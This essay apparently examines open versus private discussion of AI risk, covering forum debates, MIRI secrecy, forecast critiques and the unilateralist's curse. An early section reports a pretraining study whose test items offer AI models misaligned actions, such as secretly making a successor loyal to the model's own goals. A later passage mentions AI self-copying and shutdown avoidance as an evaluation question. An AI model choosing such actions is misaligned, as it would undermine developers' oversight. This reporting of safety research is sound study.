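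The American parties had not clearly divided over AI by the middle of 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state regulation of AI from a budget bill. The few members of Congress who had spoken publicly about AGI came almost equally from both parties. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a commentary from May 2026, reported that Americans disliked AI but did not rank it among their 20 most important issues, though a January survey had found it rising faster than any other issue. A subject can become partisan quickly once voters care about it, so this may change. But there is no good evidence so far that public discussion of AI risk has divided the parties, and the two surveys, which dealt with jobs, don't show what effect warnings about extinction would have.

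### Can descriptions of bad AI produce bad AI?

Companies that build language models first train them to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. After this stage, called pretraining, they turn the model into a helpful assistant in later stages called post-training. The pretraining text includes novels about murderous computers, news about chatbots and long forum posts about how AI might deceive its makers. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner drew attention to the possibility of "self-fulfilling misalignment", in which a model behaves badly because its training text led it to predict that AI behaves badly. If a company tells such a model that it is an AI assistant, the model may continue the text the way stories about AI usually go.

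Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each version learned from about 550 billion tokens, or words and pieces of words. The first used ordinary internet text. For the second, they removed documents that discussed AI in general or portrayed intelligent machines and other nonhuman beings as evil, about 9% of the main collection. The other two used ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced serious temptations and either gave in, for one version, or behaved well, for the other.

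They then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor, and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Tice and colleagues had invented documents about situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but wrote none to match the questions drawn from textbooks, so the textbook questions tested whether a lesson carried over to new situations. The percentages show how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

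| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The first two rows support Turner's hypothesis, because the model trained on less text about AI chose the misaligned action less often. But the filter removed most discussion of AI, including neutral and favourable discussion, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from safety researchers' warnings and how much from science fiction. The third row is weaker evidence, because adding billions of tokens about misbehaving AI raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six points on the familiar questions and not at all on the others.

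Post-training reduced the differences but did not remove them. When Tice and colleagues also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the version with stories of well-behaved AI. The version with stories of misbehaving AI also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn what bad behaviour looks like before post-training can easily steer it away. But some versions that received the stories of misbehaving AI only late in training stayed worse after post-training.

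These models are far smaller than the ones companies sell. They answered multiple-choice questions rather than carrying out long tasks, so the test shows an inclination, not what a capable AI agent would do given the chance. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat each training run to measure random variation in the results. They also left out the more intensive kinds of post-training that leading companies now use, which might erase the effect.

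### Better training text as an alternative to silence

A developer who takes the hypothesis seriously can filter the training text or add better examples. In these experiments, adding examples reduced misaligned choices on article questions by 36 points, compared with 14 for filtering. Doing both gave about the same result as adding examples alone. Most of the benefit remained when Tice and colleagues added the examples only in roughly the last tenth of pretraining, so a company could improve an existing model without paying to train a new one. The models' average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

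A writer who withholds a warning about dangerous AI filters very little out of a model's training data. A 10,000-word essay is roughly 13,000 tokens. The stories of misbehaving AI in the main stage of training came to about five billion tokens, or nearly 400,000 such essays, and they had only a small effect. An essay that many people copy and discuss would have more effect, and larger models might learn more from each essay. But the internet already contains so much about dangerous AI that withholding one warning will hardly change what a model learns.

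If people stopped discussing AI risks in public, developers would also lose material they need for the better remedy. Tice and colleagues wrote their test questions by giving an AI model published articles, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Many of their good examples show an AI considering a harmful action, explaining why it is wrong and choosing another. Writing those examples required knowing how an AI might go wrong. Developers choose their models' training data, so they can deal with this problem while public discussion continues. If a developer takes no such precautions, its models will not become safe because a few forum users stop posting.

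## Where is the reasoning better, in closed or open discussion?

In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had long debated AI safety in public, noticed how much discussion was happening in private. Authors sometimes invited him to comment on drafts in Google Docs, which often drew about ten times as many comments as a typical post on the Alignment Forum, a public website for AI safety research. Some of the commenters almost never wrote in public. Some comments only corrected typos, but many discussed the substance. Readers of the finished article never saw the comments that the author disagreed with or had no room for. Dai thought this was a waste and asked LessWrong users why people preferred private drafts.

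Some answers were about convenience. In a shared draft, a comment sits beside the sentence it criticises, and the author can fix the sentence at once. On a forum, the author has to find time to turn scattered comments into a second version, then hope people will read it again. People invited to comment also feel that the author wants their opinion in particular.

Other answers were about the freedom to be wrong. Raemon, a LessWrong user who helped run the site, said that a careless remark in public often attracts critics who miss the point. The speaker must then either argue about a side issue or appear to have no answer. People who represent an organisation also have to consider its reputation. Another user said that polishing a comment for the public took three to five times as long. At that rate, someone who can write six private comments in an hour can write one or two public ones, so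 polishing alone could explain a good part of the difference Dai saw.

Oliver Habryka, who ran the site, thought a conversation could be only as cooperative as its least trusting pair of participants allowed. Five people form ten pairs, while 100 people form 4,950, so a large audience is almost certain to include two people who distrust each other. He thought good forum design could reduce the problem but might not solve it.

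### Drafts for a few, final versions for everyone

A user called Thrasymachus defended the usual practice of showing a draft to a few well-chosen critics before publishing it as a sensible division of labour. The critics help the author remove mistakes, and the author then publishes a version good enough to stake a reputation on. Authors usually know who can improve their work, so Thrasymachus expected a wider audience to lower the average quality of the comments. Sending someone a draft also implies a promise to take the reply seriously, which authors don't owe to every stranger on a forum. If the chosen critics all share a blind spot, other people can point it out after publication.

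Thrasymachus admitted that this arrangement could exclude capable people who didn't know the right authors, but thought they could earn invitations by writing good public comments. Dai replied that this was part of what made him anxious, because one foolish comment might cost him future invitations, and with them arguments that might not appear in public for years, if ever. He had seen two or so important drafts only because he heard of them by accident and asked for access. Raemon said this had significantly changed how he saw the problem, and another researcher reported a milder version of the same fear.

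Closed drafts let some people speak more freely but make others more cautious. An author with an established circle benefits, while a newcomer may feel that every comment is part of a job interview. Thrasymachus suggested that critics could publish their private comments themselves, but Raemon replied that in practice they don't. Raemon hoped for software that would let an author publish a draft's whole discussion with one click.

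Dai later found a more serious problem in a small sample of private documents by AI governance researchers, who study how institutions should manage AI. The researchers all seemed to assume that developers could make AI safe at a reasonable cost, and that the main task was to stop competitors from skimping on safety. But many technical researchers were already saying that no feasible amount of safety work might be enough, and that the world might have to slow or stop AI development. Each group may have been refining its plans with critics it had chosen, who shared its assumptions.

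One reader said this matched their own impression of governance researchers, while another had a very different one. Dai knew his sample was small. Some technical researchers had told him privately that they doubted their own projects would work but had not said so in public, so he suggested a private forum where both groups could speak frankly. For strategy in general, he favoured a public discussion alongside the private ones, because different settings produce different blind spots.

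### Secrecy between colleagues

In principle, an organisation could get the benefits of both by being open on the inside and closed to the outside, as *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* recommends. But Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) that MIRI had become closed on the inside too. According to her, it told researchers not to ask what their colleagues were working on, because anyone with a secret project might have to admit it. Instead, researchers had to describe their projects to an executive, who could introduce people doing similar work.

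Taylor also wrote that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when AI would arrive, arguing that a real conversation about dates would make AI come sooner. In *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), she added that they constantly urged her to consider the harm publishing might do, but not the good it might do or the harm of keeping quiet. If that is accurate, MIRI's staff considered only the reasons against publishing.

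One of her examples is much like the case of the researcher with the two techniques. She recalled Nate Soares telling her that the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already public and somebody only had to put them together. He gave no details, because they would be dangerous, and encouraged her to work it out herself. Soares later replied that he hadn't meant to call this likely and hadn't expected either of them to produce a workable design. Whoever remembered the conversation correctly, they had misunderstood each other for years about something very important. In an open discussion she could have asked which pieces he meant.

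Taylor's main complaint was that MIRI's staff and donors couldn't judge whether the secrecy was necessary, because the evidence for it was also secret. She pointed out that people can test secret knowledge without revealing it. Mathematicians in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries kept their methods to themselves but used them to win public contests. Similarly, researchers who claimed to understand AI better than their critics could have won bets against them, but she said the researchers didn't try.

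Soares thought that Taylor was honestly reporting what she remembered but had misconstrued several conversations. Other commenters defended the rules. Armies and intelligence agencies routinely tell employees only what they need for their own work, to limit the damage from mistakes, which even trustworthy people make. One commenter thought that MIRI's rules, as Taylor described them, seemed reasonable if the information really needed to be kept secret. Taylor replied that the rule against asking hid only the fact that somebody had a secret project. MIRI could have let people say "I'm working on something secret" and stop there. This is a convincing objection to that rule, but it doesn't show that MIRI was wrong to keep the projects themselves secret.

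Taylor also believed the secrecy had contributed to a psychotic episode she suffered in 2017. Scott Alexander attributed it mainly to influences outside MIRI, and she rejected his explanation. Their published exchange is not enough to establish the cause. She thought MIRI's private research after 2017 was worse than its earlier public work, but she had left by then and couldn't see most of it.

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) discusses a later MIRI project in more detail, covering a year in which Soares advised a team that grew to six junior researchers. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because the ideas might help people make AI more capable. The researchers could share their own ideas but needed his approval to repeat anything he told them. They had joined to learn how he thought, so they could seldom tell his ideas from their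 own. They would have had to work out where each part of an idea came from before telling an outsider, which strongly discouraged them from sharing at all.

Thomas Kwa, one of the six, thought this had badly hurt the team. When it finally consulted an outside safety researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. Vaniver's case for privacy depends on the small circle including somebody who knows why an idea will fail. This team's circle didn't, although such a person was available and the team eventually trusted him enough to consult him.

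Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team later, thought the secrecy rules were basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life, but he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Kwa also blamed inexperience, a very hard subject and poor communication with Soares, so secrecy was at most one cause of the failure.

Kwa suggested that such projects work in the open until they start to produce impressive results, and then go private. He doubted that a breakthrough would arrive all at once. A commenter on Taylor's post had argued, on the contrary, that by the time researchers know they have a dangerous secret, it may be too late to set up rules for keeping it. Kwa's plan suits a subject that advances by small steps, but it would not have helped the researcher with the two techniques, whose idea was dangerous as soon as she had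 it.

### What became of Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines is a good test of open discussion. She asked people not to share its graphs without context, but anyone could read the whole argument and change the numbers in the model. It has since become clear which of those numbers were wrong.

The report became known as "Bio Anchors" because Cotra based her estimate of the computation needed to train transformative AI partly on comparisons with biology, such as the human brain. She then estimated how fast developers' "effective compute" would grow, which is the computation they can afford multiplied by how efficiently their methods use it. Transformative AI becomes possible when effective compute reaches the required amount, which she thought would probably happen around 2050.

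*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Scott Alexander, 2026) found that most of Cotra's model had held up well. She had more or less predicted the enormous spending on data centres, and AI had kept improving as developers used more computation. But she predicted that effective compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, while the research group Epoch AI measured a factor of 10.7. Her largest error was about algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers get the same result with less computation. She expected these methods to make computation 1.3 times as useful each year, but they made it three times as useful.

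Cotra had relied mainly on a single study of image recognition, which implied about 1.7 times a year. She chose a lower figure because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test, while nobody could yet aim directly at transformative AI. Later work found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image test was an easy one. Alexander describes a gap of about twelve factors of ten in effective compute. If growth were steady, the different figures would close that gap in these times:

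| Yearly gain from better methods | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times, as Cotra assumed | 3.6 times | 22 |
| 1.7 times, as the image study implied | 4.7 times | 18 |
| 3 times, as Epoch AI measured | 8.3 times | 13 |
| 3 times, with Epoch AI's figures for computation too | 10.7 times | 12 |

Correcting that one figure removes nine of the ten years of error in this simplified version. A fuller calculation gives a similar result. When John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which was based on Cotra's, the estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

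Public critics had found the weak point but gave it little attention. A blogger called Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two uncertain numbers. The blogger mainly criticised the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, which has mattered less than expected, and mentioned only briefly that the estimate of algorithmic progress rested on one paper and that Cotra admitted having spent the least time on it. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn, another AI safety researcher, correctly guessed that methods would improve faster. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for important quantities that were uncertain. The model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now favour.

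Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He thought nobody could get a reliable date by combining quantities they didn't understand, and that somebody would probably invent a better way to build AI long before 2050. He was right to expect an earlier date, although the date came forward mainly because of faster progress with existing methods. Somebody reading all these criticisms in 2022 would have had good reason to doubt the date but no easy way to tell which objection mattered most.

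Publishing the model also let other people reach better answers with it. Daniel Kokotajlo had urged readers to enter their own assumptions, and he did so himself. He recalls getting a median of about 2030, twenty years earlier than Cotra's, and says that playing with the model changed his mind. He couldn't have done this if Open Philanthropy had circulated only a private memo with its conclusion. Even in 2026, Alexander noted in *Open Thread 422* that a reader's public comment had made a point about Cotra's estimate that he had never heard before.

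### A wrong number or a respectable answer?

Forum users disagree about why Cotra's report forecast such a late date for transformative AI. Alexander mainly blames one wrong figure, the one for algorithmic progress. A commenter on his article suggested that social pressure had more or less settled the answer in advance. If Cotra had used the right figure, the commenter thought, she might have adjusted others until the date sounded reasonable again. When she moved her own forecast to 2040 in 2022, she said the change came mostly from thinking and talking to people, not from events. The commenter noted that she gave about five reasons, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress, so a sensible version of the model could have produced an earlier date in 2020.

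Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom over the figure that mattered, because only one suitable study existed. The table mostly supports him. Taking that study at face value would have removed four of the nine years of error due to algorithmic progress, and correcting the other five required evidence nobody yet had. But Cotra's judgement did cause those four years of error, and nobody can tell from the numbers whether a wish to sound reasonable influenced it. The commenter agreed that the theory was worryingly hard to disprove.

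*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) blames the method instead. One of Cotra's comparisons added up the computation done by every animal brain during evolution, and over 90% of the total came from nematodes, which are tiny worms. The essay treats this strange result as a sign that the whole procedure was detached from reality. Alexander had answered that the extreme comparisons roughly cancelled out, so removing them hardly changed the forecast date. That defends the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the remaining guesses were good.

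Yudkowsky blamed Open Philanthropy more than he blamed Cotra. He thought a large organisation can easily commission a long, sincere report whose conclusion doesn't shock it. He also said his public criticism had roughly no effect on Open Philanthropy. Others replied that the report had pushed many readers towards earlier dates than they held at the time, and that Cotra had changed her own forecast within two years. Alexander and Yudkowsky both have a stake in this dispute, since Yudkowsky was the report's best-known critic and Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo regards as building on Cotra's work.

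If Yudkowsky is right about Open Philanthropy, publishing an argument can bring out good criticism without making the people in charge act on it. One commenter on the essay concluded instead that Cotra's exercise had some value in private, but that nobody should publish an estimate that needed so many caveats. Keeping it private might have spared some readers a misleading date, but it would also have kept the model from Kokotajlo and others who improved on it.

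### "AI 2027" and a curve that reached infinity

Kokotajlo's experience shows how a closed employer can keep good forecasts out of public debate. In 2021 he published an imagined history of AI up to 2026 that proved remarkably accurate, and he promised a sequel. OpenAI then hired him and limited what he could say publicly about the future. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, the sequel did not appear while he worked there. He left in 2024, and the sequel later came out as *AI 2027*.

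Before publishing it in April 2025, the team ran about 25 strategy exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. Two months later a physicist who writes as "titotal" published a long criticism of the model behind the dates. One version of that model used the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. It assumed that this length would double in about 4.5 months, and that each later doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is then

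4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches tasks of infinite length in less than four years, wherever it starts, so an AI that could manage only a fraction of a second of work would become superhuman almost as soon as one that could already manage an hour. Titotal also found that a graph the team had shared didn't match the curve in its model. More than 100 people had missed or accepted these problems in a closed review, though most of them were probably reading the story and not the code.

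Eli Lifland, who had led the timelines work, accepted some of the criticisms, corrected the published explanation and defended the idea that progress would accelerate. At the end of 2025 the team replaced the model with one that put the full automation of programming about three years later, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less in the meantime. Private conversation also played a part. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo announced a median of late 2029 in August 2025, the day after a talk with Ryan Greenblatt, whose public analysis he recommended.

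By the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated programming had moved earlier again, to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project attributed the change to a new version of METR's measurements, results from newer AI models, and evidence that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling in less than 5.5 months. The team later changed its forecasting model to allow for the time developers need to train a new system before they benefit from better methods, which makes an extremely rapid take-off less likely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also says that the dates assume developers go as fast as they technically can, so an agreement to slow down would make the dates later.

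The scenario has been more accurate than criticism of its model might suggest. In it, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If events continue at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, as the team estimated, AI would reach that level between about June 2027 and January 2028. Titotal was right that the curve was a poor reason for the date, but the date could still be roughly right. Public criticism improved the explanation and the model, but the latest changes to the dates came mostly from new evidence about AI.

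### Putting sceptics and worriers together

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make predictions more accurate, has tried a more organised kind of private discussion. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts on AI and other dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier contests. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and later worked in mixed teams. The institute rewarded good forecasts and persuasive arguments.

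Four months of discussion between AI experts and superforecasters changed few minds. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. One participant, Peter McCluskey, wrote that he had noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise in his discussions, and that many superforecasters suspected the recent progress was hype. Although the organisers had brought the two groups together, some sceptics did not get to question anyone who understood the technology well.

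In 2025 the institute scored the forecasts whose dates had passed. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance by then and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that result and three standard tests of AI, the experts had given an average probability of about 25% to what happened and the superforecasters about 10%.

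The experts therefore did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's subjects. The institute also found no clear link between people's accuracy on these short-term questions and how likely they thought human extinction was. A forecaster can be wrong about a mathematics contest and right about extinction, so the scores don't show which group's extinction forecasts were closer. Even after four months of organised argument, though, most participants did not foresee how much AI would progress in the next three years.

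The institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller group of 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking. The median sceptic put in about 80 hours and the median worried participant about 30. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

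This time the institute also asked them to find questions whose answers would change their minds by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants expected even this answer to close only about one point of the 20-point gap between the groups. They agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity very severe harm within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such harm could happen, which each side might never have learned from reading the other's articles.

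Reasoning can improve even if nobody changes sides, because people may come to understand an opponent's view and still have good grounds to reject it. But neither study gave the same questions to a similar group arguing in public, so they can't show whether private discussion works better. What happened with the two published forecasts doesn't settle this either, because nobody knows what a few more well-chosen reviewers would have caught. It does show that strangers can find important mistakes that a careful private review missed, if the author publishes the working as well as the predicted date.

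## Who decides what stays private, and how outsiders can check

Titotal found the flaw in the curve behind *AI 2027* because the team had published its model. When people keep their reasoning private, outsiders can't look for such flaws, so it matters who decides to keep it private and whether anyone else can check that decision. Often no single person controls the decision, because several people may know the same secret and any of them can reveal it.

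### One optimist is enough

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered groups in which each member can do something that affects everyone. The members all want what is best for everyone, but each relies on their own judgement, so a harmful act happens as soon as one person mistakenly thinks it is a good idea. The most mistaken optimist therefore tends to decide for the whole group, a problem they called the unilateralist's curse.

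Suppose revealing a secret would do harm, and each of *n* people who know it has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking that it would do good. The chance that at least one of them reveals it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 5%, each person judges such cases correctly 19 times out of 20. The chance that at least one person misjudges a given case is still 23% with five people and 64% with 20, even though nobody in this example is selfish or reckless.

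People are less likely to misjudge a disaster than a mild harm. In the paper's model, each person's estimate is the true value of the act plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one of four people acts is about 50% if the true value is −1 and about 9% if it is −2. The curse therefore leads mostly to mildly harmful disclosures, though the rarer serious ones may do more damage in total.

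The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently. If all 20 people trust the same expert, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance of a harmful disclosure falls from 64% to 5%. But a vote would then add nothing, because everyone would repeat the expert's opinion. A commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* imagined a population in which 90% of people take their view from one guru, while the other 10% follow many different teachers and all think the guru is wrong. The minority's agreement may be better evidence than the majority's. AI safety researchers read the same forums and work for a few organisations, so 20 of them may hold far fewer than 20 independent opinions.

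### Acting as a group

Bostrom and colleagues thought that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They can start by sharing their evidence and reasons, which may show who has made a mistake. But to do that they need to know who else has the secret, and sharing the evidence may be the harm they are trying to avoid. If the researcher with the two techniques asks her colleagues whether they have noticed the combination, she reveals it to those who haven't. People can also share everything they know and still disagree.

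If she can't consult the others who know the secret, she can give her own judgement less weight. Her decision makes a difference only if everyone else has chosen to stay silent, so she should ask whether publishing would still seem right if they had all judged it harmful. To do this well, she needs a rough idea of how many others know.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out a complication. If everyone reasons this way, they will all stay silent whatever they privately think, so no one can learn anything from the others' silence. Each person may as well trust their own judgement, but if they all do that, silence becomes informative again. One solution is for people who favour publishing to do so only some of the time, at random. In the essay's example, 15 people each judge correctly 75% of the time, and those who favour publishing should each publish with a probability of about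 15%. By the essay's formulas, the group would then release a harmful paper 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone simply followed their own judgement. It would fail to release a useful paper 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

Deferring to the group is therefore much safer if its members can communicate. They can follow an existing law or custom, or hold a vote and accept the result even if they disagree with it. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. National laws help less when people in several countries know a secret, because someone in the most permissive country may be free to reveal it.

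When a vote is impossible, each person can imagine one and publish only if they think most of the people who know the secret would vote to publish. The researcher could do this without telling anyone about her idea. But this works well only if she predicts the others' views correctly, and she may overestimate how many share hers.

*The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* objects to making deference a general rule. Its examples of people who were right to defy a group include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. The essay argues that most people already hesitate to defy a group, so one more reason to conform would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues accepted that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, but suspected that people remember the successes better than the failures.

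Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thought the curse mattered most where society has no later check to catch mistakes, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He gave future AI as an example of all three. By contrast, a chemist who finds a promising drug can pass it on despite doubts about side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Publishing a dangerous technique fits Armstrong's description well, because nobody can withdraw it if it proves harmful. A mistaken forecast is less dangerous, since other people can criticise it and its author can correct it.

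### One pessimist can be enough too

The same formula applies when any one person can block something useful. If 20 people each have a veto, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking a useful disclosure would do harm, the chance that somebody blocks it is again 64%. Bostrom and colleagues compared this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Armstrong advises people with a veto to raise their estimate of the benefits, just as people who can act alone should lower theirs.

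Suppose five people review each disclosure, and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. Their mistakes then depend heavily on how many of them have to approve it:

| Approvals needed | Chance of releasing something harmful | Chance of blocking something useful |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 23% | Below 0.01% |
| Three | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Four | Below 0.01% | 2.3% |
| All five | Below 0.01% | 23% |

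Conjecture's policy required everyone on a private project to agree before the company made it public. On these figures, that rule would block almost a quarter of a five-person project's useful disclosures before the trusted outsiders considered them. Requiring approval from four of the five would block about a tenth as many and would still almost never release anything harmful.

A group can publish a secret later but can't take it back once it's out, which is a good reason to lean towards caution. But waiting can also do permanent harm. If the researcher's forecast is right and she publishes it four years late, governments will have lost four of their five years to prepare.

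In *Don't share information exfohazardous on others' AI risk* (2023), Thane Ruthenis asked safety researchers not to share information that is hazardous on someone else's view of the risk, even if they think that view is wrong. This rule seems to give everyone a veto. Ruthenis argued that researchers disagree about what is dangerous and that the correct view may look ridiculous to most of them, so real hazards will leak out if they all repeat whatever they personally consider harmless.

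One reader asked what would happen if Alice told him about her research and Bob, who had nothing to do with it, considered it dangerous. He said the policy would be terrible if it required him to obey Bob, since some people think almost everything is dangerous. Ruthenis replied that only the person who shared the information could restrict it, so Bob would have no say. If each of 20 researchers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a useful idea, giving all of them a veto would block it 64% of the time, compared with 5% if only the person who shared it had a veto.

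Ruthenis also made an exception for information that people already knew or later discovered for themselves. Otherwise a stranger could stop you from ever mentioning a commonly known subject by calling it a hazard. With the exception, telling you a secret doesn't make you more likely to spread it, so people can safely confide in you. Ruthenis thought that ideally the restriction would last only as long as you would have needed to find the idea yourself.

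The rule is reasonable as a promise between colleagues, but it is hard to apply honestly. As Ruthenis acknowledged, a hint can lead people towards an idea that they later believe they found alone. The rule also stops you from publishing a refutation of a secret you think is mistaken, so the person who told you and anyone else who hears it in confidence may go on believing it.

### Asking someone both sides trust

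Outsiders need a way to check whether secrecy is justified without learning the secret. In the 2019 discussion of timelines, Jessica Taylor suggested that if Alice can't tell Bob why a subject is dangerous, she could tell Carol, whom they both trust, and Carol could then tell Bob how serious the danger is. This would partly answer dxu's worry about punishing honest silence, because Alice could show good faith without telling Bob the secret.

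Vaniver doubted that there were any generally trusted people. In Taylor's proposal, only Alice and Bob have to trust Carol, but a secret about the future of AI also matters to companies, governments and voters. If five such groups each independently trusted half of the candidates, all five would trust only about 3% of them. Carol also has to understand the secret, and many people who know enough about AI already work for one of the parties.

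Bob should also consider how likely Carol would be to call a harmless secret dangerous. Suppose he initially gives Alice's secret a 20% chance of being dangerous. If Carol judges both dangerous and harmless secrets correctly 80% of the time, her warning should raise his estimate to 50%. But if she belongs to Alice's circle and would also call 60% of harmless secrets dangerous, her warning should raise it only to 25%. An intermediary from outside the circle is therefore much more useful, though Alice may be less willing to confide in one.

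### What reviewers can certify

A panel can replace Carol. In March 2019 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and other groups, held a dinner with OpenAI to try this out. OpenAI had recently published a paper on its language model GPT-2 without releasing the trained model. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley explain in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that the guests played the review panel of an imaginary company and had to decide whether to publish inventions such as a system that generates video or one that finds security flaws in software.

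The guests considered how likely and serious misuse would be, what resources it would take, and what people would lose if publication came later. They recognised that other laboratories might soon make the same discovery, so refusing to publish might only delay it by a few months or years. Whether the delay was worthwhile would depend on what people could do with the extra time. Security researchers already give a software company time to fix a flaw before they announce it. The researcher with the two techniques could similarly show her argument to a government safety agency a year before she publishes it, though no agency could fix the combination the way a company fixes its software.

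Leibowicz and colleagues also surveyed 20 AI researchers. Some favoured openness in almost all cases, some favoured review before publication, and others favoured sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field restricted publication, it should adopt common standards across organisations. Because the inventions in the exercise were imaginary, it shows what reviewers would consider but not whether they would make good decisions.

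Other proposals would let outsiders examine the evidence itself. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked whether researchers could share some sensitive results only with organisations that met standards for security and ethics. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a "disclosure ladder" with four levels. At one, researchers share a model or their test records with approved outsiders who try to repeat the result. At another, they register that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk has fallen or somebody finds a defence.

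These methods certify different things:

| Method | What it can certify | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted intermediary | One informed person thinks the danger is serious | The intermediary shares the secret-keeper's mistakes |
| Review panel | Several people weighed the risks before deciding | The panel has an interest in the decision |
| Approved outsiders repeat the work | The result is real | Publishing the result would have been harmless |
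| Public register | Somebody claimed to have a secret on a certain date, and gave a reason | The secret is worthless |

None of these methods would help outsiders much with the researcher's forecast at first. Nobody can repeat a prediction about the next five years, and an expert who finds her argument convincing may be wrong too. But she could leave a sealed copy with a public register. If somebody built transformative AI five years later by combining the same two techniques, the copy would show that she had good reasons. People would then have cause to trust her next forecast, though it would be too late for governments to use the first one.

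Review can also hide information that is merely embarrassing. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) points out that a publisher with a stake in an AI model could suppress evidence of its dangers and call this responsible release. A register of each decision and the reason for it would make such abuse easier to notice. Publishers could also let people who don't depend on them see the evidence, as some AI companies now do with outside evaluators.

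### Whose decision is it?

A secret can affect far more people than the few who know it. In the forum discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one participant recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it. The speakers took short timelines seriously but demanded that their listeners keep this secret. They feared, as Karnofsky did, that other people would learn that AI was important without learning that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory, and the details of the event remain confidential. But if it is accurate, researchers who relied on Open Philanthropy's grants may have planned their careers without knowing how soon people close to it thought AI might arrive.

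The strongest argument for letting a small group decide is that outsiders can't vote on a secret without hearing it. An early version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives the example of a few experts who know how to make HIV spread through the air. If they explained the method so that the public could vote on releasing it, they would already have released it. The paper suggests that the experts instead imagine what most people would decide if they knew the method. That is better than ignoring the public, but the experts would still be the ones judging what the public wants, and nobody else could check their judgment.

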